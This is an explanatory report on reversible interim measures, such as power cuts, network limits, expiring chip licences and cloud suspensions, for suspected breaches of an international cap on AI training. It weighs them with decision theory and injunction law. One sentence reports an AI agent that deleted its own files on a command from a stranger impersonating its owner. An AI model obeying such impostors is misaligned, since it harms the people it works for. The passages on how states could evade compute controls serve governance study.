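# Reversible interim measures for suspected violations of an AI agreement

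## The gap between suspecting a violation and proving it

An interim measure is a temporary restriction or demand that applies while someone checks a suspected violation, before anyone has decided whether it occurred. Courts freeze bank accounts before trial, and customs officers hold a container while a laboratory tests its contents. This report considers interim measures for an international agreement that limits how states train artificial intelligence, a setting where governments have hardly tried them. If one state suspects another of breaking such an agreement, gathering proof may take longer than finishing the forbidden work, but a forceful reaction to weak evidence may start a conflict over nothing. Interim measures would apply between suspicion and proof, and whoever imposed them would have to undo them if the suspicion is not borne out.

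No agreement limiting AI training is in force, so the evidence on how reversible interim measures would work comes mostly from theory, engineering studies, draft texts, and other fields of law and arms control. The closest real-world case is a US order of June 2026 that took two AI models offline for 18 days, but it applied to companies, not to another state.

### What a training run is, and why anyone would cap one

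A modern AI model is a collection of numbers called weights, and the biggest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. To train a model, a computer feeds it a batch of text or other data, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. This would take one processor lifetimes, so developers spread the work over thousands of AI chips (processors specialised for training and running models) that constantly exchange results over a fast network. The whole process, from the first batch to the finished weights, is called a training run, and large runs take weeks or months. During a run, engineers save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, so that a crash does not destroy all their work.

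Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of additions and multiplications it performs. Because chips differ in speed, researchers usually convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. One H100-equivalent performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses this rate, as do the calculations in the following sections. The duration of a run in seconds is its total FLOP divided by the product of 10¹⁵ and the number of H100-equivalents.

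The MIRI draft would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing that by 10¹⁵ gives a billion chip-seconds, or roughly 11,600 days of work for a single chip. Spread over more chips, it goes quickly:

| Size of run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 11.6 days | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 116 days | 11.6 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.2 years | 116 days | 11.6 days |

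The times in the table are minimums. Real clusters lose much of their capacity to waiting and breakdowns, and Scher and colleagues assume that chips achieve half their rated speed when estimating the cost of runs. At that speed, all the times in the table would double. For comparison, they estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 chips would have taken between five and nine days.

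The limit applies to the size of the run rather than the abilities of the resulting model, mostly because outsiders can check size and cannot yet check much else. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, by a group of independent scientists, judges that present techniques for looking inside a model are too weak to prove anything to another party. Computing power is easier to check and control. The most advanced models need a great deal of it, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The chips that supply it sit in large buildings that draw a lot of electricity. Inspectors can count the chips, suppliers can withhold them, and a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

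The size of a training run is only a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and that a run of any given size will produce a more capable model as algorithms and data improve. A cap that is useful today would probably have to be lowered later, and a violation would then take fewer chips and less time.

### What the United States and China have agreed so far

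Any such cap would depend above all on the two countries that lead in AI. They are talking, though not about limits on training.

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which predates the September 2026 summit, describes the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva dialogue did not continue under the next US administration.

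China and the United States resumed talks in September 2026, at first within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports only these two points. The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Some observers likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue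 amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for it, or what each side would tell the other.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that, besides the channel, he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. He described the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had made public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent suggested that each side could use the channel to send prompt warnings about serious incidents with its own models. An accusation about the other side's hidden data centre is a different sort of message, and neither government has announced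 that the channel would carry it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which adds that Washington had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Bessent described the most specific outcome the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). As of early December 2026, public reports do not make clear whether the separate round of the dialogue due in November took place. A cap on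 training, and any right to inspect or suspend, would have to be worked out almost from scratch.

### Detection, confirmation and response

If a cap did exist, enforcing it would take three steps, which people easily confuse. Detection means receiving a signal that something may be wrong, such as a satellite image, an odd pattern of electricity use, a batch of chips missing from the records, or a tip from an employee. Confirmation means having evidence that persuades others, including governments that would rather not take sides. Response is what the other parties then do.

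Detection works fairly well for large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of enforcement methods, puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, the power draw of some 10,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites can identify these sites by their cooling equipment. Based on the table above, a 10-megawatt site could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day. A site a tenth of that size, which satellites might well miss, could do it in under two weeks.

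The large number of AI chips also makes them hard to track. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, has located the facilities that house only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only at large facilities, and a determined effort backed by intelligence services would surely find more. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands to millions still have no known owner. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would be about one in every two thousand. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues quote, about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, the cluster would cost a little over $300 million, which many governments could afford.

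Confirming a violation is harder, because a data centre that trains a new model looks much like one that runs an existing model for customers. Both use the same chips and cooling, and a lot of power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors that operators could add to existing hardware, but these measure energy and traffic and cannot show what the chips are computing. Chips with built-in verification might show this. Experts disagree widely about them, with some estimating two years and tens of millions of dollars and others calling them impossible. A state that is complying may still have good reasons to keep inspectors out, since the same data centre can hold trade secrets and military work.

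An invented case shows how proof can come long after suspicion. States A and B have agreed to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. B secretly starts a training run of ten times that size on 10,000 chips in a converted warehouse. The run needs eleven and a half days at full speed and passes the cap on day two. On day four, one of A's satellites photographs new cooling equipment on the roof, and by the end of day five A's analysts have linked the building to a missing consignment of chips. A asks for an explanation, and on day eight B replies that the warehouse runs a translation service. Other governments find A's pictures suggestive but ask for more evidence. The run ends on day twelve. Inspectors get in on day twenty and find the chips running translation software. The finished weights, which fit on a few storage drives, left the building a week earlier. In the third month, an engineer who worked there provides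 proof of the violation.

A got its signal on day five, when the run had used about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That was already over the cap, but it was less than half of the compute B planned to use, and a half-trained model is worth much less than a finished one. By the time A could prove a violation, the run had finished.

### Waiting, acting and the measures in between

If the warehouse really were a translation service, the roof and B's answer on day eight would be the same, and the missing chips could be a clerical error. On day five, A cannot tell which case it faces. If A waits for proof and the run is real, B gets its model. If A sabotages or bombs the warehouse and the suspicion is wrong, it has attacked a lawful business on another state's soil, and B will retaliate. The two states could then escalate, each responding to the other's step with a more harmful one, even though no violation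 had occurred.

Both errors do harm, and reducing the risk of one usually raises the risk of the other. Better detection and faster confirmation would shrink the problem, but the prospects for them are mixed. In Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as a cap is lowered and the relevant sites get smaller. The analysis covers only technical feasibility, and legal and political obstacles would slow confirmation further.

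Interim measures are meant to give A something to do on day five. The most direct measure is to suspend the chips or access to them. An operator can cut the power, a cloud company can lock a customer's account, or a chip can stop by itself when its operating licence, a cryptographic permission that someone must keep renewing, expires. This is technically simple in a monitored facility, where, as Koopmanschap and Barten observe, the operator can cut power to every chip from a single point. But the operator may be the party under suspicion, and in an undeclared warehouse A has no agreed way to shut the chips off.

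A demand for immediate inspection does not stop anything by itself. A run can continue while inspectors wait for access, unless the demand is paired with a hold, a measure that halts something already under way. Inspection can shorten the wait for confirmation, but the inspected side loses secrecy that it cannot regain. Even basic facts, such as a site's location or computing capacity, can reveal strategic secrets, a difficulty that the UN Scientific Advisory Board calls the transparency-security tradeoff.

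Governments can also hold a shipment of chips, or of the machines that make them, while they check where it is going. This is practical because few companies supply the essential parts and equipment. Only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips. A hold can limit what a suspect is able to do in the future, but it can't stop a training run that already has its chips.

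### Four tests

Four tests make it possible to compare measures as different as a power cut and a delayed cargo.

Speed means how soon a measure takes effect after the signal, relative to the time the suspected run still needs. On 10,000 chips, each day of delay adds about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is most of the 10²⁴ cap. A two-week procedure may be quick by diplomatic standards but useless here, though it could be fast enough for a run of several months.

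A fast measure may still fail to stop the activity. Locking one cloud account does little if the developer has another elsewhere, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can get around some controls by renting computers in another jurisdiction. Switching chips off is more effective if inspectors or instruments confirm that they stay off, which is called verified shutdown.

The next consideration is reversibility, which is whether the target can return to its earlier position if the suspicion proves false. Power is easily restored and a detained ship can sail on, but the lost time can't be recovered. Ten thousand chips left idle for a week forgo about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of computation, more than the entire training of DeepSeek-R1 took, and money can only partly compensate for that. Inspections can't be fully reversed either, because the inspectors still know what they saw. Reversibility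 also depends on whether the measure actually ends, and therefore on its lifting condition, the stated fact or date on which it lapses. A suspension isn't really temporary if the other side can extend it at will.

The last test is how the target is likely to interpret the measure. B might take a sudden loss of power at its largest data centre for a routine check under the agreement or for the start of an attack. A cargo that fails to arrive could be just as ambiguous in a year when the two governments are already in dispute over chip exports. B's interpretation will depend largely on whether it agreed to the procedure beforehand and whether someone can explain within the hour what is happening and when it will end. The US–China incident channel is the obvious place for that call, once the two governments have agreed who will answer it.

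## What decision theory says about acting reversibly under doubt

On day five, state A suspected the warehouse but could not prove anything. It could wait, use force, or impose a hold while it checked. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, compares such options by expected harm, which is the harm an option might do multiplied by the chance of that harm. Five quantities are enough to work out when a hold has the lowest expected harm, and the answer depends largely on how badly the other side reacts to the hold.

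### Waiting, force and holding compared

Let *p* be the probability that the violation is real, and *L* the loss if a real run finishes. *W* is the cost of forceful action against an innocent party. A hold costs *h*, and *r* is the chance that it fails to stop a real run, for instance because B has more chips in another building. Suppose too that checking settles the question, but only after an unhindered run would have finished. The expected costs are then:

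- waiting: *pL*
- force: (1 − *p*)*W*
- holding: *h* + *prL*

A loses by waiting only if the run is real, and by using force only if it is not. A hold brings a loss of *h* in either case, and A still suffers the full loss if the run is real and the hold fails.

Suppose *L* = 100, *W* = 60 and *r* = 0.2. The numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter. If holds did not exist, A should wait when *p* is below 0.375 and use force when it is above, because at 0.375 the expected loss is 37.5 either way. This rule is uncomfortable because at *p* = 0.4 A would attack the warehouse even though the suspicion is more likely wrong than right.

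Holding is better than waiting when *p* is above *h*/(*L*(1 − *r*)), and better than force when *p* is below (*W* − *h*)/(*W* + *rL*). With *h* = 4, these limits are 4/80 = 0.05 and 56/80 = 0.70, so holding is the best option for any *p* between them. At *p* = 0.4, holding has an expected loss of 12, a third of the expected loss from force.

B may take the hold as hostile, perhaps as the start of an attack. If the chance of this is one in five, and the resulting quarrel does as much harm as wrongful force would, then *h* rises by 12 (a fifth of 60) to 16, and the range of *p* in which holding is best shrinks to 0.20–0.55. At *h* = 30 the range vanishes. The three options are then equally good at *p* = 0.375, and at any other *p* A does better by waiting or using force. The chance of a hostile reading only has to reach about 43% for *h* to rise to 30.

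| Probability that the violation is real | Waiting | Force | Hold, *h* = 4 | Hold, *h* = 16 | Hold, *h* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 58.8 | 4.4 | 16.4 | 30.4 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 54 | 6 | 18 | 32 |
| 0.30 | 30 | 42 | 10 | 22 | 36 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 24 | 16 | 28 | 42 |
| 0.80 | 80 | 12 | 20 | 32 | 46 |

Whatever the numbers, a hold is the best option at some level of suspicion only if *h* is less than (1 − *r*) × *WL*/(*W* + *L*). The fraction *WL*/(*W* + *L*) is what A would expect to lose at its point of greatest doubt without a hold, which is 37.5 here. A leakier hold needs a lower *h* to be worth using. If *r* is 0.6 instead of 0.2, the limit on *h* falls from 30 to 15, and the hold with an *h* of 16 is never the best option. A hold on an undeclared warehouse is probably one of the leakier ones.

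The model makes force look better than it is because it assumes that an attack on a guilty B always works and brings A no losses. A guilty government can shoot back just as an innocent one can. A more realistic value for attacking a guilty B would make A slower to use force.

### The value of finding out first

Economists worked out the case for reversible choices in the 1970s, while thinking about dams and wilderness. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) considered land that a developer could build on now or later but could never restore. If people may later learn how much the untouched land is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value that a simple comparison of averages leaves out. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value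 of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose a dam would be worth 50, and the valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth 0 or 90. The valley is worth 45 on average, so a government that has to decide today builds the dam. If it could wait a year at a cost of 5 and learn the valley's true value, half the time it would keep a valley worth 90 and half the time it would build a dam worth 50. That averages 70, or 65 after the cost of waiting. Waiting is better than building at once by 15, only because the government can act on what it learns.

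In the valley, doing nothing keeps both choices open. In the warehouse, doing nothing for a week closes one of them, because the run finishes, and a strike closes the other. So option value is not a general argument for caution or an argument for striking early. It supports only a step that stops the run and lets B start again.

It also supports such a step only if A expects to learn something. Suppose that checking has an even chance of settling the matter, and that if it fails, A must choose between lifting the hold and using force, knowing no more than it did on day five. The hold with *h* = 4 is then best between about 0.10 and 0.52, instead of 0.05 and 0.70, and the hold with *h* = 16 is never best. A state that can stop chips but has no right to look inside the building would therefore bear the burden of the delay and still have to guess.

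### The rule for preliminary injunctions

Courts decide under the same kind of doubt. A preliminary injunction forbids a party from doing something, such as publishing a trade secret, until the trial is over. International courts can issue comparable orders to states, known as provisional measures. In 1978 the law professor John Leubsdorf proposed that judges choose whichever course risks the smaller irreparable loss of rights, and illustrated the idea with a welfare claim. Mullenix (1987) criticizes this example at length in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*.

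In Leubsdorf's example, a poor man claims an extra $20 a month from an agency. The money would be worth $32 a month to him because he could buy food in bulk. Judgment is five months away, and neither side could recover its losses afterwards, so the man has $160 at stake and the agency has $100. If his chance of winning is 40%, refusing an interim order to pay him has an expected loss of 40% of $160, or $64, while granting it has an expected loss of 60% of $100, or $60. The judge should therefore grant the order even though the man will probably lose the case.

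The American judge Richard Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, turned this into a formula. A judge, he wrote, must "minimize the costs of being mistaken", and should grant the injunction only if *P* × *H*p is greater than (1 − *P*) × *H*d. Here *P* is the plaintiff's chance of winning, *H*p the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and *H*d the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. In that case, a nearly insolvent manufacturer of surgical staplers had broken with its distributor, which held stock worth between $10 million and $30 million. The distributor's loss was irreparable mainly because the manufacturer would be unable to pay damages. The distributor had posted a $5 million bond, which gave the manufacturer some protection against the harm of a wrongful injunction.

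With *L* and *W* as the two harms, the formula favors force over waiting when the probability of a violation is above 0.375. For a hold, the formula differs slightly from the model above because a court ignores the harm to a defendant who turns out to be in the wrong. Bray (2026) explains in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* that such a defendant has lost only what it would have lost by obeying the law. Between states, a guilty B can still retaliate over a hold, so A has to count *h* whether or not B is guilty. With *h* = 16, this raises the probability at which holding becomes better than waiting from about 0.17 to 0.20.

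A bigger difference is that in the warehouse case A is both plaintiff and judge. A judge is supposed to weigh the harm to both parties and has no stake in the result, whereas A will tend to count harm to B only to the extent that it also hurts A. A also sets *p* itself, from intelligence that it may not want to show anyone.

Brooks (2023) rejects the injunction formula but keeps its concern with reversibility. In his example, a judge leans slightly towards letting an execution go ahead, but thinks there is a 40% chance that more evidence would change her mind. She should grant a stay, and she can reach that answer without weighing harms, by comparing how easily each order could be reversed. Brooks objects that weighing harms lets judges replace the law with their own policy views, when lawmakers have already done the weighing. There is no such law yet for AI training. An agreement could supply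 it by fixing in advance how much evidence justifies a hold, which would leave the parties less to argue about once a violation is suspected.

### What invented numbers cannot settle

Mullenix mainly objects that the formula is falsely precise. In the welfare example, the judge should grant the order if the man's chance is 39% and refuse it if his chance is 38%, but no judge can tell those apart. She also points out that the $32 is the man's own valuation of $20 worth of groceries. With both stakes at $100, the answer reverses. Posner had said that the formula was not meant as a "quantitative straitjacket", but Mullenix replies that it has no use without quantities. The remedies scholar Douglas Laycock, whom Bray quotes, goes further and argues that no single number could represent any of the variables even in theory, because each stands for a range of possible developments, with the probabilities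 changing at every point in the range.

These objections are stronger in the warehouse case. Lawyers can at least draw on past cases, whereas nobody has a record of prohibited training runs from which to estimate *p*. Estimates of *L* also differ enormously, since the scale at which a model becomes dangerous is unknown. Suppose *h* = 16 and *p* = 0.3, with the other numbers as before. Three officials who agree on all the evidence about the warehouse could still recommend different actions because they disagree about *L*. One who considers the cap a formality and puts *L* at 20 should wait. One who puts *L* at 100 should choose a hold. One who thinks the model could be catastrophic and puts *L* at 1,000 should use force, because a one-in-five chance that the hold fails is too much to accept. At that value of *L*, a hold is best only if *p* is between 0.02 and about 0.17.

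So the model cannot show that any actual measure is worth taking, but it does show which facts to look for: how often holds leak, how soon checking produces an answer, and how targets respond. Engineering tests and the history of inspections can provide some evidence about these facts, but not about *L*.

### An opponent who plans ahead

The model also assumes that the hold doesn't affect B's behavior. A real government would anticipate the hold, or at least notice it, and adapt.

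B might use the time to hide evidence. B would learn from a hold that A has found something, and would have enough time before inspectors arrive to move a checkpoint to another site, change the software and prepare the staff. In the model, *r* goes up and the chance that checking settles anything goes down. Secretly watching the building for a few more days could then be worth more than stopping the chips, unless A can get inspectors in at about the same time. The simple model leaves out this active kind of waiting, because in it A learns nothing useful before the run ends.

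A might also misuse the hold. If the two states are competing in AI, A benefits when chips in B's data centres sit idle. If *h* is 16 and this benefit is also worth 16, A loses nothing by holding B's chips when B is innocent, and it gains from a hold on the slightest suspicion. The bond in the stapler case suggests a remedy. If A had to pay 20 whenever a suspicion proved false, it would again prefer a hold to waiting only when *p* was above 0.20. But the bond would have to be large enough to deter A, and someone other than A would have to decide when it was due. Bray notes that American federal courts often fail to apply the bond requirement in their own rules.

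A hold can also continue indefinitely. Bray describes a "lock-in" effect in judges, who become attached to their first view of a case once they have stated it in public. Officials who have publicly announced a suspicion have the same reason to keep believing it, and they also know they will be blamed if they lift the hold and the run turns out to be real. B bears most of the loss from continuing the hold, but that loss adds up. If each week adds a loss of 4, the total after eight weeks is 32, which no level of suspicion on day five would have justified.

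Bray proposes that courts put expiry dates on more injunctions and have the parties name milestones at which the judge reviews them. If B, the target, controls the evidence, it can stall inspectors until a hold with a fixed expiry date runs out. If the hold instead lasts until A is satisfied, A can prolong it by withholding its approval. One option is an expiry date that is extended only if B refuses access, with a third party judging whether it has. This would remove much of B's incentive to stall, though B could still dispute what counts as access.

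### How the other side reads a limited move

The case for a hold depends most on the remaining quantity, *h*. Part of *h* is the physical cost of idle chips. The rest depends on what B thinks A is doing, and the historical evidence on that part is discouraging.

In *Deterrence and Perception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis observes that leaders know how hard it is to read others' intentions but generally believe that their own are clear. As a result, they rarely consider how their actions look to an adversary. Third parties can misread those actions too. During a dispute with Japan in 1907–1908, President Theodore Roosevelt played up the tension, expecting Britain to restrain the Japanese. British officials concluded instead that Washington needed a warning. A government that imposes a hold to show the world how serious a violation is could likewise lead others to conclude that it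 is the one that needs a warning.

The economist Thomas Schelling was more hopeful about limited moves. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he argued that opponents can keep to limits without talking, provided the limits are simple and conspicuous. In his example, from the Second World War, both sides could recognise a rule of "no gas", whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. By that reasoning, B could recognise a hold as limited if it covered one named building and ended on a stated date. A vague slowdown in chip deliveries would leave B guessing how far A meant to go. Schelling's limits held partly because each side could see whether the other was keeping to them, so his argument is weaker for measures that work out of sight, such as a licence server that stops responding.

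Even a hold that B understands perfectly may start a spiral. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* summarises Jervis's work on the security dilemma, which explains how states that want only to be safe can still end up at war. Many of the steps that make one state safer make the others less safe. A stops B's chips to protect itself. B, now knowing that A can do this, moves its next cluster underground and plans to stop A's chips in turn. A takes the secrecy as evidence of guilt. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* describes a spiral as any conflict that feeds itself in this way.

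In an opposing theory, the deterrence model, the mistake is to be too gentle, because an aggressor takes restraint for weakness. A teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare compares the two theories. In both, governments choose policies that lead to war because they wrongly expect the other side to comply, but the misperceptions are opposite. A hold makes matters worse if B is frightened, but so does failing to impose one if B is testing how much it can get away with. On day five, A doesn't know which is true of B or what is in the warehouse. Schelling's advice does little harm in either case, since a plainly limited hold is less alarming to a frightened government and still stops an opportunistic one.

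Repetition makes the problem harder, because most alarms about rare events are false. Suppose A monitors 200 sites, two break the cap in a given year, and A's methods catch 90% of violators but also flag 5% of innocent sites. A will get about twelve alarms a year, of which ten are false, so *p* after an alarm is only about 0.15. At *h* = 4, a hold is still the best response to each alarm. But *h* is unlikely to stay at 4 for a government that has put up with ten mistaken holds in a year, and once it passes about 12, A would do better to wait. B could speed up the rise in *h* by staging harmless but suspicious activity until A's complaints lost all credibility.

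What each side knows about the mistakes matters a good deal. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) models rivals who repeatedly misread each other's actions. In the model, public misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict traps, in which the two sides stay hostile. If a hold ends with a published finding that the warehouse ran a translation service, both governments know that A made a mistake. If A lifts the hold without telling B what prompted it, B has to guess. Intelligence agencies will usually prefer to lift it quietly, because they dislike revealing what they can see.

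## Whether AI training can be stopped and restarted without lasting damage

Large training runs already stop every few hours because of failures. When Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run failed unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, according to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting how training runs perform. The chips work in lockstep, so one broken chip can halt the rest. Developers have had to get good at restarting, and the same methods would work after a hold, so the loss of completed work can be small. Idle chips and lost time do more harm, which depends on what the hold stops and for how long.

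### How a run resumes

A checkpoint records the model's weights, the state of the optimizer (the software that decides how far to adjust each weight) and the seeds of the random number generators. After a failure, engineers isolate the faulty part, load the latest checkpoint and repeat the work done since it was saved.

*PHOENIX* (2026), which proposes a faster way to recover, gives timings for a small model trained on 64 machines. The run saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, or about every 2.9 hours, and each save took 8.9 seconds. An ordinary restart took 150 seconds, plus the time needed to repeat the work done since the last save. Repeating that work took 37 seconds when a simulated failure came just after a save, and 82 minutes when it came halfway to the next. Bigger jobs take longer to start. *FFTrainer* (2025) reports that setting up communication between 2,048 chips can take 1,000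 seconds before the chips can load their parts of the model.

Redoing three hours of work on the 10,000 chips in the warehouse would take about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1% of the planned run. With a few minutes' warning, B's engineers could save a checkpoint before stopping and lose almost nothing, but a guilty B could also use the warning to start copying the checkpoint elsewhere.

Checkpoints protect a prohibited training run just as well as a lawful one, so if A lifts the hold without finding out what the chips were doing, B can resume a prohibited run where it stopped.

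### Cutting the power

The simplest hold is to turn the chips off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two versions. In the first, the operator disconnects a whole data centre from its main and backup power. Outsiders can confirm this from the site's power draw, if they know what generators it has, and perhaps from thermal images. The chips stop at once, and the operator undoes the hold by restoring power and loading the last checkpoint.

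Shutting down the chips needs no new technology. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives data-centre-level controls its highest rating for readiness. But the operator can turn the chips back on at any time, so a verified shutdown needs checks for as long as the hold lasts, as the MIRI draft would require.

Cutting power to the building also stops everything else in it, which is why Scher and Thiergart advise against housing AI chips with other important computers. In their second version, the operator unplugs only the AI servers, and cameras or inspectors confirm it. AI chips need racks, cooling and network cables to work, so the operator could prove that they are off by stacking them on a table. Stacking the chips is convincing but slow to undo, because technicians would have to reinstall and test thousands of them.

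A gentler hold would leave the power on and restrict the network. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection can carry text to and from customers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during training, so a developer could keep serving customers while its training run was on hold. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access to the site. The network limit may not work for long, though. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents at ordinary internet speeds.

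All three methods need a willing operator on site, which A does not have in the warehouse.

### Licences that run out

Some researchers therefore want chips that stop by themselves when an operating licence lapses. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block any signal telling it to stop, but can't forge the permission it needs to continue.

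*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides such a system into a licence, a meter and a throttle. The licence is a cryptographically signed message that allows a set amount of work. The meter, which is on the chip, counts the work, for instance in clock cycles. When the allowance runs out, the throttle slows or stops the chip. Each licence names one chip and carries a serial number, so the owner cannot copy it to other chips or use it twice. Intel already sells a related system, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock functions of a chip.

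An owner might try to disable the meter. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes making that harder by building thousands of small, independent circuits into each chip, each controlling an essential function. Every circuit generates a random number and needs a signed licence that matches it. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without breaking the chip. Ten thousand circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an H100.

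How quickly this hold works depends on the length of the licence. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, 100,000 chips perform 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 8.6 × 10²⁴ a day. If the authority that issues licences stops renewing them just after a renewal, the chips can still do this much work:

| Length of licence | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10²² FLOP | 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
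| 1 day | 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1 week | 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Under a one-week licence, 100,000 chips can do sixty times as much computation as the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP allows for a single run. A licence would have to last less than 2.8 hours to stop them before they reached the cap.

Suppose the chips in the warehouse needed weekly licences and B had renewed them on the first morning. If the authority refused the next renewal, the run would stop at the end of day seven, about 60% complete. But if B had last renewed them late on day five, just before A's analysts reached their conclusion, the run would finish. With daily licences it would stop by the end of day six at the latest, about half complete.

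If a measure only slows the chips, training can continue. Ansari describes one proposal in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, 100,000 chips would match 1,000 at full speed, enough to finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under twelve days.

Shorter licences stop a run sooner but make accidents more serious. If licences lasted an hour, an hour-long fault at the licensing authority could shut down every data centre that depended on it, which a government might mistake for an attack. Petrie suggests licences that last days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. In Petrie's design, the allowance also resets to zero whenever a chip loses power, so a data centre recovering from an ordinary blackout would need new licences to restart.

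A new licence is normally enough to undo this hold. But if every copy of the signing keys were destroyed, no one could issue a valid licence again, and the chips would be permanently disabled, including those of states that nobody suspected. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places. However, each backup could be stolen, and a thief with the keys could license any number of chips. Requiring several parties to sign each licence would reduce that risk.

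None of this is available on AI chips today. Barnett and colleagues give controls built into chips their lowest rating for readiness. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that a firmware update could add licences to existing chips within one to three years, but that a state could probably defeat it unless cameras or similar safeguards exposed the tampering. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" based partly on licences, but concede that not all of the hardware is ready.

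### Remote commands and cloud accounts

Remote deactivation, in which an authority sends a chip a command to stop, would take effect within seconds, and another command could reverse it. However, as Petrie and colleagues point out, the owner can disconnect the chip from the network. To get around this, the chip could be made to contact trusted servers regularly and stop if it gets no reply, which amounts to a very short-lived licence. Ansari concludes that remote deactivation still needs research.

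The system would also have to check who sent the command. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an AI agent that shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had changed his display name to match that of the agent's owner.

Ansari notes that cloud providers routinely suspend accounts or reduce the number of chips a customer may use. These restrictions can take effect within minutes without the customer's help. They are controlled by the provider, or in practice by the government that can give the provider orders. Restoring access is just as quick if the provider has kept the customer's checkpoints and has not rented the chips to somebody else. An agreement could require providers to keep the checkpoints and reserve the chips.

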